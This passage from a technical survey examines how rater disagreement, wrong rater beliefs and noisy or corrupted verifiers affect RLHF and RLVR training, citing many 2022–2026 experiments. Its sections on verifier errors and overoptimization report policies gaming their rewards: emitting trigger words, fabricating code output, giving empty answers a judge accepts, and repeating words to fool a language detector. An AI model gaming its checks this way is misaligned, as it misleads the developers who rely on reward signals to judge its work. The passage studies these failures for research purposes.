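A KL limit can make the problem worse. Let s be 5 again, and suppose 97% of users value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. X would win 71% of direct votes against Y. But if Z appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as X or Y, the reward model mostly learns how each does against Z. X wins 3.2% of those comparisons and Y wins 3.6%, because of the 3% who strongly prefer it, so Y gets the higher score. If the KL limit makes Z almost unreachable, the policy favors Y, which has an average benefit of 0.03, over X, which has 0.19.

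The example depends on a large difference between the responses that raters compared and those that the starting model tends to write. Developers can avoid this difference by having raters compare responses from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the lowest possible distortion. It uses no scores and looks for a policy that raters prefer at least half the time to any other policy within the KL limit. This policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that provides the most benefit. Bounding the logistic curve between two straight lines converts this win rate into a limit on the ratio of the two policies' average benefits. In standard RLHF, the reward model compares two responses through their results against other responses,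 so the same argument needs the conversion twice, which squares the limit.

Nash learning would still produce answer A in the 60–40 example if the votes were reliable, because A wins the only comparison. It removes the extra damage from forcing all comparisons onto one scale, but it cannot recover information missing from the votes. The worst cases may also be atypical, and researchers dispute how well RLHF serves the average user. The bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues with the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

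### Raters with wrong beliefs about the model

Two raters who want the same thing may disagree because they believe different things about what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a poor one. A rater who overestimates the car's driving will choose the cliff road, and a car trained on that label may drive off the cliff.

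Their theorem concerns tasks with many steps, in which raters compare single actions by the total reward they expect to follow. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. The ideal belief is one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on those comparisons could produce. If a rater's estimate for one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy's expected total reward falls by at most:

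δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. This is because the mistake changes the policy's choice in only one situation, each visit to that situation adds at most δ to the loss, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). An error too small to change any label causes no loss.

The theorem assumes that raters make no random mistakes and that the policy stores a separate choice for every situation and follows every label. A language model does not work like this, because training on one prompt changes its responses to others. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by using the largest δ, but the extended bound holds only if each situation has an error on just one action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and a rater believes they are worth 0.4 and 0.5. The largest error is 0.6, but the rater prefers the second action, which is worth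 1 less than the first.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs, using simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced a return of 3.1, against 1.5 for those who knew the truth. In a separate study, people who had watched a simulated car drive badly preferred safer driving than people who had watched it drive well, though the effect was small.

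This sort of disagreement is more like grader error than a difference in values, because giving raters more information can reduce it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the current model's behavior before asking them for labels.

### What the remedies remove

In the 60–40 example, different ways of handling the disagreement have the following results.

| What the policy does | Benefit to A's supporters | Benefit to B's supporters | Average |
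|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A (majority vote) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always answers B (highest average) | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Follows one randomly chosen rater | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| Answers A five times in six (max-min) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gives each user their preferred answer | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

**An explicit rule.** Training on pooled labels already optimizes an implicit rule for combining preferences, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Stating the rule lets a developer choose it. Maximizing average benefit would remove the aggregation loss of 1.4 units in the example, but the developer would need to know how strong people's preferences are. Numerical ratings could supply this information, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to each rater's true benefits by least squares recovers the average. But people use rating scales differently.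 *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 while another rates the same films 7, 8 and 9.

Chakraborty and colleagues chose a max-min rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They sort raters into groups by their labels, fit a reward model to each group, and repeatedly update the policy in favour of whichever group is currently worst off. In one test with two simulated groups, GPT-4 judged on each group's behalf and preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. Training on pooled labels with a ten-to-one majority gave 55.1% and 45.1%.

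Such a rule works best when one response can satisfy everybody. In another experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The loss here came from how the raters' preferences were combined, and a better rule could remove it.

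If the groups' wishes conflict, the max-min rule only moves the loss from one group to another. In the table, it raises the worst-off group's benefit from 0 to 0.83, but the average benefit is less than half of what it would be if the model always answered B. The result also depends on the zero point of each group's scale. If each user's favourite response counts as zero and the alternative as a loss, the model answers A only one time in six under the rule. The developer has to choose the zero point because comparisons show only differences in benefit.

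If the policy follows one randomly chosen rater, raters have no incentive to lie, because a rater's report matters only when the policy adopts it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a method that raters cannot manipulate. In the 60–40 case, the rule recovers only 0.56 of the 1.4 units of aggregation loss.

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response, usually as a mean and a variance, so that developers can see which responses divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which standard each rater had used. The responses themselves could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

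A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, rather than a single score. A cautious developer can train on a low percentile of those scores instead of the mean, to avoid responses that some raters strongly dislike. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A distributional model preferred it 32% of the time when responses were compared by mean score, but 13% when they were compared by lowest percentile. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

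The standard deviation of a predicted reward does not show whether individual raters were inconsistent or disagreed with each other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone also cannot determine the size of the means or the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

Fang and colleagues proved that two extra labels per response solve this problem, if each records whether the response's value exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the value is normally distributed. If a response is judged to be above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures are 98% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5. In their experiments, they took these labels from other reward models or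 AI judges, so the estimated spread may not match the spread among users.

A distributional model can reduce the aggregation loss if it has accurate strengths of preference. It does not reduce the single-answer loss, because it represents the differences between users but does not identify which kind of user is asking.

**Personalization.** A policy can reduce the single-answer loss only if it has some information about the user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies policies that receive the user's group memberships as input, for example from account settings or saved memories. Its algorithm achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee (the formula above) in every group at once, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons required grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional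 to the size of the smallest group.

How much this helps depends on how well the groups predict preferences. If membership doesn't predict what people want, the worst case is as bad as before. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Between these extremes, the remaining loss is proportional to the disagreement within the group. When s is 5 and a group's best single response falls short of its members' own favourites by 0.05 on average, the policy loses at most 0.08 relative to that best response, plus sampling error. Brodkey and colleagues also tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

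Shen and colleagues trained several reward models on unlabelled comparisons, then trained a router to weight them according to the context. On a dataset whose prompts stated what the user cared about, such as humor or scientific rigor, this method reached 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for a single reward model. On a second dataset, the improvement was only from 76% to 78%. These results show that a grader can use stated preferences, which is easier than inferring them from a user's behavior.

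Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* for personalization as the general solution, but acknowledges that it could trap users in filter bubbles or help a model manipulate them. Gârbacea proposes personalizing only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Users who want something the limits rule out still get a response they like less, and developers still have to decide whose judgement sets the limits.

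Asking the user a clarifying question can supply the missing information. In the 60–40 example, a question that always revealed the user's preference would add 0.6 units on average to a policy that answers B, and 2.0 units to one that answers A. Asking is worthwhile if the average user loses less than this gain to delay and annoyance. It does not help if users cannot say what they want before they see it, or if they hold false beliefs about which response will serve them.

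Asking and personalizing both gain little when people with different favourites would be content with the same response. Comparisons don't reveal this, because raters have to choose between responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia accepted or rejected each response separately, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. The participants accepted 65% of responses overall, so this much overlap would be likely even if they had judged independently. Labels that recorded only the favourite would not have shown a developer that giving everyone the same response lost little in these cases.

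## Experiments that put errors into the verifier

Researchers can test the theory of verifier errors by corrupting a trusted verifier's verdicts, or its answer key, in a known way during training. They then score the trained policy with the uncorrupted verifier. Studies published in 2026 reached seemingly conflicting conclusions: an imperfect verifier is good enough, extra computation cannot make up for verifier errors, and noisy data is destructive. Much of the conflict arises because the groups introduced different errors.

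### Verdicts flipped at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They used 374 exercises for training and 90 for validation. Each model wrote 16 programs per exercise, and each program's reward was the fraction of the tests it passed. A response without a properly marked block of code got a reward of −0.25.

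The verdicts on one exercise form a grid of 16 programs by three tests. The researchers flipped passes to fails and fails to passes with probability p, in four patterns: single verdicts, all the verdicts on one program, one test's verdicts on all 16 programs, or the whole grid. They drew new flips each time an exercise came up, which was about 33 times per exercise over 260 steps of 48 exercises each.

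Most of the runs flipped whole grids and trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Each score below is the average reward on the validation exercises late in training, over the three to six runs in that row. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Grids flipped | Late score | Change from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
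| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays within one point up to 20% noise and reaches about two points at 30%. The intervals at 20% include losses of almost three points, so the results do not establish a safe noise level. The intervals reflect variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of the 90 exercises.

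The policy can learn from flipped grids because a flip exactly reverses the advantages. If only one of four programs passes, a flip changes its advantage from 1.73 to −1.73 and the others' from −0.58 to 0.58. If A stands for the clean advantages, the average over many encounters is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. Over 33 encounters, the verifier pushes the policy in the right direction about 26 times and in the wrong direction about seven times. At 40% noise, only 20% of the signal remains, and at 50%, none does.

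Flipping each program's verdicts separately does more damage than flipping the whole grid, even though both change each program's average reward by the same amount. Suppose 15 of 16 programs pass every test and one passes none. With correct verdicts, the wrong program has an advantage of −3.87. If whole grids flip 10% of the time, its average advantage is −3.10. If each program's verdicts flip separately 10% of the time, the average is only −2.28, because mistaken rejections of correct programs increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. When all 16 programs are correct, flipping the whole grid leaves every advantage at zero, while separate flips would create false differences in 81% of such groups.

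The results at 10% noise fit this account. These are scores at the last shared checkpoint, after 260 steps.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verdicts) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's verdicts on all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All verdicts on one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single verdicts | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, the two patterns that treat all 16 programs alike did less harm than the other two. But the last three rows come from only one or two runs per model, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

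The researchers never flipped the penalty for a missing code block, which complicates the comparison. At 50% noise the verdicts on the code carry no information, yet the best checkpoints averaged 0.599, well above the starting score. Early responses often ran out of space before reaching an answer, so a policy could improve its score just by finishing within the limit. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this gain from better programming.

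They also could not determine whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In a further set of runs, they made two independent random draws for each exercise, one to decide whether every pass became a fail and the other to decide whether every fail became a pass. If only one of these changes happens, all 16 programs earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing about their correctness. If both happen, passes and fails are swapped. A run with 30% false negatives and 5% false positives therefore gets essentially the same mix of updates as a run with the rates swapped. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising readers to prioritize precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, but its latest version disclaims any such general preference.

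The evidence from other settings is limited. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% noise, based on one run per condition. Llama 3.1 8B showed no steady trend as noise increased, but its scores dropped sharply late in training even with clean rewards.

### A language model as the judge

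Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for clean training. They made one run with each judge.

With the smaller judge, the policy's performance peaked after 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This is the usual sign of overoptimization. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passes in their own runs, but the smaller one was less precise.

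With 40% of the grids flipped at random, the best score was still 0.817, so the small judge did more harm than heavy random noise. This suggests that the pattern of its errors mattered, though the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The researchers measured each judge only on programs written by the policy it had trained. A policy that writes more wrong programs gives its judge more chances to accept one, which lowers the judge's precision even if its false positive rate stays the same.

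### Whether more computation makes up for errors

The theory behind "rate, not fate" implies that a policy with a noisy verifier should catch up if it trains for long enough. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested whether more computation closes the gap. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They flipped each response's reward independently, with false positive and false negative rates between 0% and 50%, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per problem. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model.

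More responses improved accuracy, but the noisy runs stayed behind. Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded that computation cannot replace a good verifier and that false negatives do more harm than false positives. They summarized the larger model's final accuracy with a fitted equation, in which x is the false positive rate, p the false negative rate and r the number of responses per problem:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 × log₂ r

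The equation explains about 78% of the variation between runs, but it does not support the claim that false negatives always hurt. With no false positives, predicted accuracy rises until false negatives reach about 27%, where it is 7.9 points higher than with a perfect verifier. Adding false negatives lowers predicted accuracy from the start only if the false positive rate is above about 29%. The researchers took the highest prediction, which has no false negatives and 30% false positives, as a sign that false negatives only do harm, but it shows only that they do harm when false positives are that common.

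The fit for the smaller model is different again. The table shows the change in final accuracy that each equation predicts, in points relative to a perfect verifier.

| Errors | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives only | +8.5 | −6.1 |
| 30% false negatives only | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 30% of both | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| 40% of both | −17.8 | −29.9 |

For the smaller model, false positives alone do more harm than false negatives alone, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. For the larger model, the two kinds of error are almost interchangeable. Its equation is close to 0.51 + 0.57s − s², plus the term for the number of responses, where s is the sum of the two error rates. Since s equals 1 − J, where J is Youden's index, the fit is better evidence that J summarizes the effect of random errors than that one kind of error is worse than the other.

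The predicted gains from errors may not be real. If accuracy stays level at low error rates and then drops steeply, a quadratic curve fitted to the data will bulge upwards in the middle and can show an improvement that never happened. Chance could add to the apparent gain, because each combination was run only once. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the predicted optimum.

The equation cannot test the main claim about computation either, because it adds 3.4 points for every doubling of the number of responses, whatever the error rates. The gap between a clean and a noisy verifier is therefore constant by construction. The individual runs are better evidence, but they are mixed. Runs reported in an appendix used equal rates of both errors and between 4 and 64 responses per problem. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 responses than with a perfect verifier and four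 responses. The smaller model did so even with 40% errors. Using sixteen times as many responses could therefore make up for substantial noise, at least when compared with a clean run that used very few responses.

The theory's prediction also concerns the number of training steps, which the experiment did not vary. The researchers limited every run to one pass through the data because the training reward levelled off early, but the appendix reports that runs with high error rates took many more steps to approach their final accuracy. The study shows that noisy verifiers reduce performance when the amount of training is fixed, but it doesn't establish what accuracy longer training would reach.

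### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A rise in benchmark scores does not show that a policy learned from its rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers, 21.4 with random rewards, and 13.8 with rewards for any response in the right format.

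Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no consistent improvement. On this model and benchmark, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random ones did, so any effect of verifier errors would be hard to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains from random rewards did not carry over to other models, with Llama and OLMo2 improving little or getting worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition.

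*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can change each token's probability. With a common setting, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by 20%, but still applies updates that would reverse the change. With random rewards, a probability that has moved outside these limits therefore tends to move back towards them, as a derivation by Plesner and colleagues also shows.

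This drift affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 108%, so it can cross only the lower limit, at 72%, and drift back up. A token with a probability of 5% can cross either limit, at 4% or 6%, and drift back. Overall, training reinforces what the model already tended to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which often led to correct answers.

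Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems. Random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance.

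In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for signs of memorization. After training on spurious rewards, the model predicted the answers better but the questions worse. They traced this to a circuit in which layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored solution and later layers adapt to it.

Neither explanation covers all the results. According to Gupta and Joshi, later work found that the bias from clipping was too small to provide a learning signal and that random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's responses are. It also points out that the prompts in the earlier experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. A model can gain points just by learning to box its answers, and the 13.8-point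 gain from the format reward suggests how large this effect could be. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related concern when they compared the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with official figures for the same models.

The most recent evidence suggests that the effect of random rewards depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares checkpoints from different stages of a model's earlier training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards, while later ones improved with correct rewards. Some checkpoints from an intermediate stage called mid-training reached high accuracy even with random rewards. When two checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, the later and more accurate one gained more on average. Random rewards may therefore bring out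 abilities that a model already has but seldom uses.

The cause remains in dispute. Even so, if a model improves despite a faulty verifier, researchers need to compare it with a model trained on random rewards, preferably by testing both on problems written after the original model was trained. Otherwise they may mistake ability the original model already had for tolerance of verifier errors.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

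Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect answers that the model had produced. It scored within five points of the same model trained on correct answers, which suggested that the quality of the answer key hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled 20 of these supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format.

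They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge compared the recorded answers with these lists, and the researchers inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose recorded answers really were wrong.

Training on this cleaned set of wrong answers reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with a correct answer key on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, the last two being American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The finding undermines the earlier result for incorrect labels but does not explain the gains from random rewards.

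Unlike the errors in the earlier experiments, these errors never change. If the answer key to a problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response on every pass through the data, so training on the problem more times does not cancel the error. Only wrong responses can earn a reward, so J for that problem is zero or negative.

A wrong key can also reinforce mistakes the model is already inclined to make. Because the answers in the wrong key came from the same model, its average reward was about two and a half times as high with that key as with the correct one. Its responses became less varied and, on the AIME problems, shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens to 932. Accuracy kept improving for about 600 steps with the correct key, but with the wrong key it peaked at around 200 steps and then declined. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer than it had before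 training.

Random numbers in the answer key did still more damage, lowering accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Random rewards had improved the same model in the experiments of Shao and colleagues, but there a correct response was as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. A random number in the key is almost never the right answer, so nearly every reward goes to a wrong response that happens to match it.

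The performance loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half the answers in the key wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, to which they gave the true error rate. All five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. In Text2SQL tasks, a model translates a question into a database query, and the verifier checks whether the query returns the same result as the query in the answer key. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original version, so the problem affects large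 models too.

### Ambiguous questions and human disagreement

Some errors in a Text2SQL answer key are plain mistakes, such as a query that reads the wrong column. Others arise because the question has more than one reasonable meaning. If a manager asks which customers spent the most last year, one analyst may count the previous calendar year and another the past twelve months. They may also differ over whether to subtract refunds or how to handle ties. Their queries can return different customers even though each query correctly answers the question as the analyst understood it.

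The answer key records only one of these interpretations, so a verifier that compares results without error can still reject a query that gives some users exactly what they wanted. Human disagreement therefore affects even a task that developers regard as verifiable, where it looks like a false negative. As with disagreement between raters, a more accurate grader will not help. The developer has to reword the question, accept both queries or let the policy ask which period the user means.

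A mathematics problem with several valid answers is a simpler case. Mathematicians would agree that all the answers are right, so adding the missing ones to the answer key fixes the error. Zhu and Kang found that the key lacked valid answers for 9.0% of the problems in the original noisy dataset.

Their Text2SQL experiment does not measure how much of the loss came from disagreement. One author proposed each correction, a second checked it, and another settled any conflict. Only two conflicts arose, perhaps because most of the errors were clear, or perhaps because the second author accepted any reasonable reading. The low number does not show that two people working separately would have written equivalent queries. The models were also tested against corrected answers. If the corrections to the training and test sets resolved ambiguous questions in similar ways, some of the gain may have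 come from learning those conventions.

### Why the conclusions differ

The same error rate can mean different things in these experiments. When Plesner and colleagues flipped half the grids, they removed all information about correctness from every exercise. When Zhu and Kang made half the key wrong, the other half still gave perfect rewards, and performance fell by only a few points. At low rates, however, flips did less harm than errors in the key. Flipping 20% of the grids lowered performance by about 0.6 points, while corrupting 10% of the key lowered it by 1.5. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the difference is plausible because flips that change each time the model sees an exercise can cancel out, while errors in the key are the same every time.

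The training budget also matters, and its effect depends on the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues trained their policies on each exercise about 33 times, so random flips could average out. Mitsuhashi and colleagues made only one pass, so the noise could average out only across responses and different problems. The gap they found could therefore reflect slower learning. The decline after about 200 steps suggests that extra training does not correct for a wrong answer key.

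Models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a rate of 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for tolerance comes largely from one model family.

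Most real verifier errors recur whenever the same response does, which makes them more like mistakes in an answer key than random errors. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not cover such persistent errors, so the tolerance they found is a poor guide to how many errors a developer can safely ignore.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key affects only the problems it belongs to, but some persistent errors depend on what the policy writes and can affect every problem. Egashira and colleagues put such errors into the verifier for a task of adding and subtracting long decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

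In some runs the verifier also passed any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it but mostly kept doing the sums properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with other common phrases. Training levelled off early if responses containing the phrase were already better than average, and collapsed if they were worse.

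A verifier with a lower error rate did not always produce a better policy. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and training stalled when nearly every response passed. Another accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, so it made fewer errors at the start. The policy trained with this second verifier ended up worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

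Persistent false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo3-7B, kept using English but repeated words until the language detector misclassified its responses. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

Using a correct verifier on every tenth step largely prevented a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct reasoning.

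All these errors were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP's unit tests. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and another used newer tests, about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on 250 exercises, with five runs per set of tests, and recorded the main hypotheses and criteria in advance.

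Training rewards were 8.4 points higher with the original tests, partly because those tests passed wrong programs. On new exercises, however, the policy trained on them was only 0.2 points worse, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for the loss. Similar runs with two other small models also kept the loss within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. This margin is generous, since training improved accuracy on new MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in total. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a quarter to a third of that improvement.

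The wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already wrote programs with the same faults. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per exercise before training and used those that passed only the original tests to rank the exercises. This ranking predicted where errors would occur, with a correlation of 0.80 with the false positives during training. A developer could use this check to decide which tests to improve first.

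Natural errors are sometimes harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe runs by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model judged mathematics answers with a simple yes or no. Five of the ten policies collapsed, mostly into giving empty responses that the judge accepted. The same empty response works on many questions, whereas MBPP's tests accept different wrong programs on different exercises. A policy that learns to exploit one gap in those tests therefore gains little on the other exercises.

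## Experiments with simulated raters whose true preferences are known

Researchers who corrupt a verifier can still score the policy with the correct one, but they can observe human raters' true preferences only through the labels the raters give. Experiments with simulated raters avoid this problem by replacing the human with a large reward model, called the gold model, which labels pairs of responses. The researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, optimize a policy against the proxy, and score the policy's responses with both models. The gold reward measures how well the policy satisfies the true preferences, but a developer would normally see only the proxy reward. Since the researchers know the true preferences, they can also flip some of the labels and leave everything else unchanged.

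### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, all from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses and always chose the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no random mistakes. The researchers then optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

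As optimization went on, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gold reward:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so if the peak came at N = 19, the gain would be gone by about N = 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

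Random error in the proxy's scores cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting high scores then partly selects lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings only this much gold reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of each point gained in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward then rises less than the proxy reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike any in the comparisons used to train the proxy. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

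Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence.

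Developers often collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this k times over a distance d adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward. Because the gain is proportional to β, fresh labels reduce the loss from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from random noise.

Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, produce a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this formula. Correcting for response length did not prevent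 the fall.

### A law for the number of comparisons

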